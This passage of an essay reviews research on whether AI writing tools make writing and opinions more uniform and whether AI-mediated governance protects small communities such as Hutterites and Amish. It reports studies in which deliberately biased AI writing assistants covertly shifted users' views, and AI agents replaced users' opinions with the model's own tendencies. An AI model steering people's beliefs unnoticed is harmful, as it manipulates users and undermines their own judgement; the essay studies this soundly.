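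AI affected more than the choice of dishes. A simple program could tell from the leave emails whether the writer was Indian or American 82.9% of the time when the writer hadn't used AI, but only 60% of the time when they had. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time in the AI group. AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries, so better grammar didn't explain the change. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. One of the AI users called it a time of "happiness and warmth".

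But many writers resisted the suggestions. The share of Indians who chose Christmas hardly changed, at 3 of 24 without AI and 5 of 36 with it. The similarity scores are also less certain than they look, because Agarwal and colleagues treated 6,960 pairs of essays as separate observations when they came from only 118 people. The study also did not test whether the Indians who left out Laxmi had stopped worshipping her.

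### A study of 880,000 texts

The largest study is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It used more than 880,000 texts and combined an experiment with data on real writing. Its well-known result, a 21–50% fall in variation, comes from the experiment.

For that experiment, they had three older models rewrite 1,000 research abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories, all from before ChatGPT's release. They scored the complexity of each text's language and calculated the variance, a measure of how widely the scores were spread. The table shows how the variance changed under two of the instructions they gave the models.

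| Model | Instruction | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro | Correct syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Correct syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Correct syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve cases, though by only 18% in one of them, and rose in one of the other two. By an automatic measure, the rewritten texts kept nearly all their meaning. This is strong evidence that those models made style less varied when they rewrote whole texts, but it doesn't show that the world's writing has become 21–50% less varied.

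Sourati and colleagues studied real writing from 2018 onwards, using 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 American local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts. In all three collections, the variance in complexity declined after ChatGPT appeared. They also found that months with more AI-written text preceded months with less variety on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news articles.

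This evidence is suggestive, but other explanations remain. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. The Reddit test used twenty earlier months to predict each month, but the series was only 83 months long, which left little data for checking the predictions. For news, the sharpest fall came when ChatGPT was released, yet the amount of AI text didn't predict it. Journalists may have begun to imitate AI's style, as Sourati and colleagues suggest, or something else may have changed at the same time.

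The researchers also tested how much a text revealed about its writer after AI rewriting. Programs that guessed writers' age, politics, personality and moral values did about six percentage points worse on the rewritten texts. Their guesses also shifted, for example towards older people, men and Democrats. But some clues survived, such as the tendency of people who cared a lot about moral purity to use more religious words. This link was as strong after rewriting as before.

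### What people believe afterwards

There is good evidence that AI suggestions can change writers' views as well as their text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI assistant set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to support that side in their posts, and their own views shifted towards it in a survey afterwards.

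A larger study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments involved 2,582 people in total, and people's attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should vote. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* gives the average shift as roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and adds that it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

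Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants didn't notice that their views had changed, and that telling them about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the change. This is a problem for communities that hope to protect their members by teaching them to distrust AI. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how the influence may work. People who write with an assistant shift from finding ideas in their own memory to judging and developing the ideas it offers, so they may never recall what they would otherwise have said.

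But AI can shift people's opinions without making them more alike. Suppose two people's views are at 2 and 4 on a five-point scale and the AI's is at 5. If both people move up by half a point, they still differ by two points. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the AI, they end up at 2.75 and 4.25, and the difference shrinks to 1.5. The average shift is half a point in both cases, so it doesn't show whether their views have converged.

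The assistants in these experiments were also biased on purpose, and two assistants with opposite biases could push people further apart. A few systems with the same bias would make a population more alike. But a colony could also give its members an assistant that favours its own doctrine, and use the same effect to keep them faithful. The experiments therefore support Shlegeris's fear of sealed communities about as well as they support the fear that AI will weaken small cultures.

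In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, the behavioural scientist Sandra Matz says that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences", and she worries that this makes people more conventional. But for a Hutterite whose preferences come from her colony, playing it safe might mean staying a Hutterite.

### Whole cultures

A few researchers have looked for changes in public language as a whole. Lee describes Juzek's 2026 study of news articles in 34 languages, which tracked the twenty words that AI favours most in each language. These words became more common in 26 of the languages, and the average increase was 15.1%. 刘's *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a September 1 *Nature* feature, describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more, and their articles became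 more alike in content and style.

These findings cover much of written culture, but vocabulary is a poor guide to how people live. Israeli newspapers could adopt the words AI uses most while Haredi families kept the Sabbath exactly as before. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that AI may standardise reasoning as well as language. The paper combines results from several fields and is better read as a warning than as a measurement of cultures.

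*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert et al., 2026) explains why such measurements are difficult. A text's meaning depends on who uses it and where, so the paper recommends that researchers involve people and study the setting as well as the AI's output. For example, two congregations might read the same AI-written prayer at a funeral, one because the minister was short of time and the other because the dead man's family chose it together over an evening. A program that compares only the texts would miss this difference.

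Researchers also need to distinguish sameness within groups from sameness between them. Hutterites dress alike, sing the same hymns and own their property together. These shared customs make a colony less varied internally but add to the variety of the country around it. If AI persuaded every young Hutterite to develop a personal style, researchers studying individuals might find more diversity even as the colony became more like everywhere else.

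Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, is less worried about whole cultures. As 刘 reports, he points out that during globalisation some large-scale measures, such as the number of languages, have fallen while new small cultures kept forming. If he is right, counting only what disappears overstates the loss of diversity. People also like to be distinctive, especially when they fear others will mistake their writing for a machine's, and some already avoid words and phrases that sound like AI.

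This reassures me more about culture in general than about the groups that exist now. A new online subculture adds variety, but it doesn't replace a language whose last speakers have died, and most don't have to bring up children. New groups could form every year without any lasting long enough to pass on its values. The wish to be distinctive may not help either. A writer who stops using words typical of AI can still hold the same values as everyone else who uses the assistant.

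*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) offers a different reason for optimism. It argues that AI may make knowledge within each field more uniform, but that this could create standard pieces that people can combine across fields, which might produce new ideas. The outcome would depend on how people used AI. Combining knowledge this way might help invention but could harm a small culture. For example, if a food company combined a Hutterite recipe with a Thai one, the Hutterite colony would be no more likely to survive.

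### Ways to restore variety

If the sameness comes partly from training, developers can change how they train models. 刘 describes a method called DARLING, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University proposed in 2025. It rewards a model for answers that are both good and different from one another, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it just for good answers. Researchers at Meta and MIT had a model identify the kind of task and then choose an instruction that encourages suitable variety. For an algebra problem, it might offer several methods that lead to the same answer.

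Users can also try to counter this sameness by telling a model about their background or giving it samples of their own writing. Alwin de Rooij, who found that AI makes creative work more alike, also thinks it can lead people away from their usual ideas, for example when they combine it with programs that explore many possibilities. In a preliminary check by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o adapted its suggestions once the text contained Indian details. But people usually can't give instructions to autocomplete in an email program, and by the time they have typed enough for it to adapt, they have seen several American suggestions.

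Instructions also have limits. Xu and colleagues told every agent which culture to represent, and the agents still gave answers that were too similar. Variety alone doesn't guarantee that a model will represent a small culture, either. A model trained for variety could give a Hutterite teacher ten very different stories about honesty, each set in a different city and each involving a wallet. She needs a model that can write well about people who share their property, as Hutterites do. That is closer to the aim of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values.

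### Long-term evidence on small communities

None of these experiments or text collections follows a small culture that differs from the mainstream over time. Most experiments cover a single session or a short period, and the real-world writing studied by Sourati and colleagues ends in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. The Hutterites are few and write little online, so they could change completely without affecting the average of 880,000 texts.

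The Amish may offer the best chance of filling the gap, because each church makes its own rules about technology. Researchers could compare churches that permit AI with similar ones nearby that don't, and record how many young people join, which customs they keep and what they say about their values in private interviews without AI. Churches that permit AI will probably be less strict to begin with, so researchers would need to start before each church decides and track how it changes afterwards.

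They would also have to wait years for results. A child who gets an AI tutor at six in 2026 will turn twenty in 2040, around the age when young Amish people decide whether to join the church. By then, many churches in the comparison group may have allowed AI too.

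## Whether AI-mediated governance protects or erodes minorities

AI-mediated governance means collective decisions in which AI systems gather views, draft compromises, represent people or apply rules. An Amish church can forbid its members to use chatbots, but such decisions would still affect it, because it can't stop the county from using AI to plan roads or write rules for schools. The table lists four roles for AI and one way a Hutterite colony could lose out in each.

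| Role | How it works | How the colony could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting views to set a model's rules | People vote on proposed rules, and a developer trains its model to follow the popular ones | The sample includes nobody from the colony |
| Drafting compromises | People send in opinions, and the system writes a statement that most of them should accept | The statement mentions the colony's concern but leaves out the exemption it wanted |
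| Representing people | Each person has an AI agent that debates and votes for them | The agent fills gaps in its knowledge of a member with ordinary opinions |
| Enforcing rules between communities | The system hears complaints, decides them and orders a remedy | The colony can't appeal to anyone else |

### Ninety-five against five

In the first three roles, the effect on minorities depends largely on how the system combines people's preferences. Suppose an AI system books appointments for a clinic with a hundred patients. Under rule A it books them on every day of the week, and under rule B on every day except Saturday. Ninety-five patients prefer A by 1 point each, because it is slightly more convenient. The other five keep the Sabbath and prefer B by 20 points each.

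| Method | For A | For B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 95 | 5 | A |
| Adding up points | 95 | 100 | B |
| Adding up points, with a limit of 10 per person | 95 | 50 | A |
| The same limit, but everybody claims 10 | 950 | 50 | A |

Adding up points protects a small group only if its members care much more than everyone else and the others report their preferences honestly. It also assumes that one person's 20 points can be compared with another's. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on a system that drafts compromises, calls that assumption questionable and warns that people could gain by overstating their preferences.

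A lottery would remove the reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies methods that nobody can manipulate, and its main example is "random dictatorship", in which the system picks one person at random and adopts that person's choice. The five would have a 5% chance of getting their rule, which is little protection if the rule lasts for decades.

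Developers usually train language models on comparisons instead of points. A rater sees two answers and picks the better one. Researchers often assume that people who care less choose less consistently:

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here d is the number of points by which the person prefers A. A patient who prefers A by 1 point chooses it 73% of the time, while the five almost never do. If each patient makes one comparison, A wins about 69 of the 100 comparisons. The result would hardly change if the five cared ten times as much, because they already choose B almost every time.

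*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures what such a method loses:

distortion = best possible average benefit ÷ average benefit achieved

If the five prefer B by 20 points, choosing A gives a distortion of 1.00 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. If they prefer it by 200, the distortion is 10 ÷ 0.95, or about 10.5, even though the comparisons look the same. Researchers disagree about how serious this is in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a paper whose title calls the usual training method "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning that it maximises total benefit fairly well.

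The clinic could also use separate settings, with Saturday appointments for the ninety-five and none for the five. Everyone would get what they want, for a total of 195 points. But someone has to decide who belongs to the five. If the clinic asks the rabbi, a girl from a Sabbath-keeping family can't book a Saturday appointment without her parents' knowledge. If it asks each patient, her parents lose a rule they expected the whole family to follow. And some rules, such as closing the main street to cars on Saturdays, have to apply to everyone.

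### Public votes on a model's rules

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an online discussion platform. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a language model to follow it.

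Anthropic wanted the sample to roughly match American adults by age, gender, income and region, but did not mention religion. Hutterites make up about one in 7,600 people in the United States and Canada, so a random sample of a thousand people from the two countries would include none 88% of the time. If a Hutterite took part and proposed a rule about shared property, hardly any of the other voters would have lived that way. Hutterites could still benefit if outsiders voted for a general rule, such as one requiring a chatbot to respect a family's faith.

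*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar, later exercise in which OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people across many countries and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some rules where they didn't. In a related study, OpenAI asked people to rate six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10. Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated those. A Hutterite could therefore record an unusual concern but couldn't find out whether other people shared it.

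In both cases the company decided what to do with the results. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the rules an evolving document and promises to invest in public feedback. Public feedback gives small groups a chance to be heard, but because the rules can change, a later version can drop one they had won.

A model may also fail to follow its own rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against their developers' published rules, using AI systems to write the test questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's models followed their rules most closely. A colony that had won a favourable rule would need similar tests, with questions about its own way of life.

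### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three forms of pluralistic alignment, or designing AI for people with differing values. "Overton" pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. The table applies each form to the question "Who should own a family's house?" A Hutterite might answer that the colony should.

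| Form | What the model does | What happens to the Hutterite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives every reasonable answer | It appears only if it counts as reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that the user chooses | It is the whole reply, if the developer allows that perspective and the model knows it well |
| Distributional | Gives answers as often as a chosen population does | It appears about once in 7,600 replies if the population is the United States and Canada, and nearly always if it is a colony |

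Sorensen and colleagues define a reasonable answer as one that some evidence supports or that "significant swaths of the population" would accept. Common ownership might qualify on the evidence, since colonies have practised it for centuries, but a belief that only four hundred people hold could easily fail. The steerable form suits small cultures best. Sorensen and colleagues say its main risk is that a broad label can reduce a complex group to a stereotype.

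They also tested whether the training that makes models helpful and safe moved their answers away from those of real populations. They measured the distance between a model's answers and the public's, which is 0 when both give each answer at the same rate. With this training, the distance from American survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Even before the training, both models were further from the American public than the Japanese public was, at 0.26. These models are now very old, and the questions were multiple-choice, so the figures are better evidence of how that training worked than of how current assistants behave.

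Since then, researchers have built methods for each form. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system that consults several models, each trained for a particular community, and merges their answers. The paper's own method trains one small model to give several perspectives by itself. Separate models would suit a group that wants to control the model that represents it, but another model would still write the summary of their answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews ways to steer a model towards a group's preferences using very little information about the group, which could help a culture that has few texts online.

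It is harder to check that a steered model applies the group's values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models meant to follow different organisations' policies when making decisions. In one field, the models were about equally accurate in their final answers but differed greatly in how well they followed the intended reasoning. Suppose a colony's assistant correctly advises a family not to buy a car. It might have applied the colony's rule against private property, or it might have based the advice only on the family's lack of money. The colony wouldn't find out which until the family inherited money and asked again.

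### The Habermas Machine

The best-known trial of an AI mediator took place in Britain. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system on 5,734 people, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that agreement would emerge from rational discussion under ideal conditions. It worked like this:

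1. Each member of a group of about five privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted several statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these rankings to choose which ones to show.
4. The members ranked the statements and privately criticised the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements, and the members ranked those too.

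In one experiment, one member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as a mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI could replace an experienced negotiator. The AI's practical advantage was that it wrote each statement in seconds.

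Groups also agreed more afterwards. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points and one split three to two scored 20. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change.

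When people disagreed, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. In an analysis of the wording, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to the minority's share of the group. The weight rose to 0.36 after members wrote criticisms. Yet people's own views moved more often towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority side in 20–26%.

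A minority can therefore have more than its share of the text and still lose members. That may be reasonable when five strangers discuss the voting age, but a colony that took part every month might get respectful statements each time while its members slowly adopted their neighbours' views. The trial can't show whether this would happen, since it measured opinions before and after short sessions. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. Groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so mediation may have this effect whether a person or an AI does it.

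The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. If religious views are as stable as views on Brexit, a colony has less to fear from mediation about its deepest commitments than from mediation about ordinary policy. But many of its customs, such as when children leave school, look like ordinary policy to outsiders.

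### Larger and less equal groups

To serve a county, AI mediation would have to work for far more than five people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that 1,000 people could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The system would find a common statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone.

Suppose twenty of the thousand are Hutterites. If the organisers seat people at random, most of the Hutterites will each sit with nine outsiders, and their objection could be dropped from their tables' statements before the second round. If the twenty sit together, they will fill two tables and their views will go forward intact. But the organisers then have to decide who counts as a Hutterite, the same problem the clinic had with its five patients. The essay also warns that a system which tries to please a very large group may produce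 short, bland statements.

Later tests found that AI summaries of large discussions neglect minorities somewhat. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 models. In its study of minority views, each model summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. An automatic judge then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the summaries represented people's views. Scores for people who thought their own view was unusual were up to 0.08 lower than for others on tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on AI. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings.

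The researchers also used software to find opinions that really were unusual, and the summaries neglected those too. Fewer than one in ten people both said they were in a minority and held an opinion the software identified as unusual. One man who used AI to help him ferment kombucha did not know this was rare. A system that protects only people who say they are in a minority would miss him.

Members of a minority can also have less power than others in the same discussion. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two kinds of help for junior members who disagreed with their group. In one, AI posted its own arguments against the emerging consensus, which made the dissenters feel less isolated and more satisfied. In the other, AI also rewrote the dissenters' private messages to hide who had sent them. The dissenters took part more, but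 felt less safe and less satisfied, because the majority dismissed the messages as coming from a machine. Under every condition, the final decision matched the senior members' preference in 80% of cases.

This experiment may be a better guide than the British one to how a colony would do against a large neighbour. A mediator can improve the discussion, but the same participants hold power afterwards.

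### Agents that speak for people

Few people have time to discuss every decision that affects them, so an AI agent could take part for them. Ramsahoye's proposed parliament of AI representatives would do this for whole cultures. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website that does it for individuals. An agent interviews its user and saves notes. It then joins discussions, writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a joint statement, and ranks the statements other agents have proposed. The user can read and change everything later.

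By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their saved notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic, on a measure where 1 means almost identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar to one another. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive either. The comparison with interviews is rough because it includes only 33 opinions from interviews, but it suggests that the model's tendencies were replacing the users' views.

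Users could have corrected this, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever revised one, and revisions affected only future discussions. Low and colleagues also describe how the site handles new statements, which could matter to an absent minority. It places each new statement in the middle of every agent's existing ranking until that agent looks at it again. If someone proposed closing all religious schools, a Hutterite who was out harvesting would count as neutral.

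They also found that the statements the agents agreed with most were less specific. "Respect for religious communities" might satisfy everyone, but a colony usually needs statements that settle a question, such as "children may leave school at 14", which would lose support.

It would help to hold an interview for each topic and to require agents to stay silent when their notes don't cover the subject. However, a colony whose agents often stayed silent would lose votes.

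### Who chooses the categories

All these methods begin with a question that someone has already worded. Suppose a county asks residents whether they own or rent their home, then uses AI to design a housing policy from their answers. A Hutterite does neither, because her community holds property in common. Whether she ticks a box or leaves the question blank, her response gives the system no information about common property.

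*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* calls this kind of loss "ontological flattening". An ontology, in this sense, is a system's working list of what exists and what counts as evidence. Flattening occurs when four things happen together:

- The meaning of a concept is disputed or depends on its setting.
- The system turns it into a fixed category or score.
- Disagreement and uncertainty drop out of the record.
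- The people affected can't challenge the category.

One of the paper's examples is a project that trained an AI system to draw more inclusive public spaces. The project worked with 30 community organisations over two years. Participants named 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. People then compared pairs of pictures 37,710 times. After training, the system's pictures were preferred more often than the original system's. But the training method needed one picture in each pair to be preferred, and many comparisons had ended in a neutral answer, which might have meant that the choice depended on who was using the square.

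In another project, a model used photographs to estimate how inclusive a street was. Participants had linked inclusion to acceptance and belonging as well as access, but photographs mostly show how a street looks. A run-down street where everybody knew the newcomers could therefore score poorly.

The paper's examples come from projects its author took part in, and they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. Every survey also simplifies, which the paper accepts if the designers explain the simplification, record dissent and let people revise it. That is a fair standard. The paper also distinguishes being consulted from having power, such as a right to stop a release or to get an answer from a named decision-maker. A right to an answer would put little burden on the county. But a colony of a hundred can't send someone to every workshop, and the paper warns that participation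 can become unpaid work.

In *Infrastructuring Contestability*, Mayer (2025) proposes that communities write the values themselves. Each community would maintain a "value profile", a machine-readable description of its values, rights and duties. Users would choose which profiles to activate, and AI systems would adapt to them and settle conflicts by published procedures. Members who disagreed with their community's profile could copy it, change it and start a new group. This resembles the division of a Hutterite colony, except that the new group would not need its own farm.

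Mayer's proposal lets individuals decide which groups they belong to. A nineteen-year-old could turn off the colony's profile on her own phone, which would make leaving easier. The elders would object that their way of life consists of rules people can't turn off one at a time. Mayer also places every profile under fixed "meta-rules" based on human rights, law and widely accepted ethics, including the protection of children. Whoever interprets the meta-rules would therefore decide disputes over whether Amish teenagers may leave school at 14.

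Nobody has tested the proposal. Mayer lists several risks, including hardened "value-silos", large communities that dominate small ones, and manipulators who join a community to change its profile. Manipulators would be a particular danger to a commune of ninety, where thirty determined newcomers could make up a quarter of the members.

### An AI umpire

An AI system that enforced rules between communities would do the job that Nozick and Alexander gave to a common authority. No AI system does this yet, so the arguments for and against it are inferences.

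Suppose a colony complains that a nearby town has diverted its stream. The system would collect records from both sides, measure the flow, apply the written rules and order the town to restore the water. Officials or machines would carry out the order. The system would have no family ties to the town and would not need its votes. It could also hear the case in the colony's dialect at almost no cost. That would matter to farmers who can't pay lawyers for years, when the town has lawyers on its staff.

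An AI umpire could also make it safer to leave a community. An AI adviser can only tell a woman where to find a hostel, but an umpire could pay for her room and replace her identity papers at any hour. Human officials could do this too, but few governments would pay for enough of them to serve every small community day and night.

The stream is an easy case because better information can settle it. Leibo and colleagues separate such disputes from those that come from incompatible values, such as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, or when Indigenous communities want developers to negotiate under traditional rules about land. An umpire can treat both sides alike in these disputes and still have to choose whose rule applies. With an AI umpire, the developers who trained it, or the government that hired them, would have made much of that choice in advance. Laukkonen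 and colleagues warn that AI meant to help people can become paternalistic if it contains hidden norms, and distinguish guidance that users agreed to from goals that others impose on them. An umpire has to bind communities that never agreed to it, so it can't avoid imposing some goals.

Leaving may also become impossible. A woman who dislikes her colony can move to the town, and a colony that dislikes one country's laws can look for another country, as the Hutterites did more than once. But if the same AI umpire governs every community, neither can escape a bad ruling by moving. To guarantee that people are free to leave their communities, the umpire might also need to know what happens inside every home, which would give a community little room to live by its own rules.

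Another difficulty is how the umpire's values could change. Human courts change partly because judges retire and younger ones see things differently. An AI umpire could apply the same values for centuries, which would be value lock-in. Letting its developers update it would avoid that danger but give them power over every community at once. An elected assembly could control the updates, but the colony would have very few votes in it.

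Supporters could reply that human umpires have often treated small groups badly, and that an AI system's decisions are easier to test. Researchers could give it thousands of invented disputes, swap the colony and the town in each, and see whether the result changed, which would be impractical with a human judge. This test would reveal favouritism towards one side, but it wouldn't show whether the rules were fair to people who own everything in common.

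Leibo and colleagues and Laukkonen and colleagues want authority to be spread out. This could mean having several AI arbitrators from different developers, human judges for disputes about values, and a right of appeal from one body to another. Such a system would limit the damage from any one developer's choices, although models from different companies may share the same assumptions. It would also cost more and take longer, and someone would still need the power to enforce the rulings.

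Helping people leave requires fewer judgements about how communities should live than any other part of the job. A government could give that task to an AI system and keep the disputes for human courts. The government would still have to set a minimum age for using the service, and a colony and a children's charity would probably disagree about what it should be.
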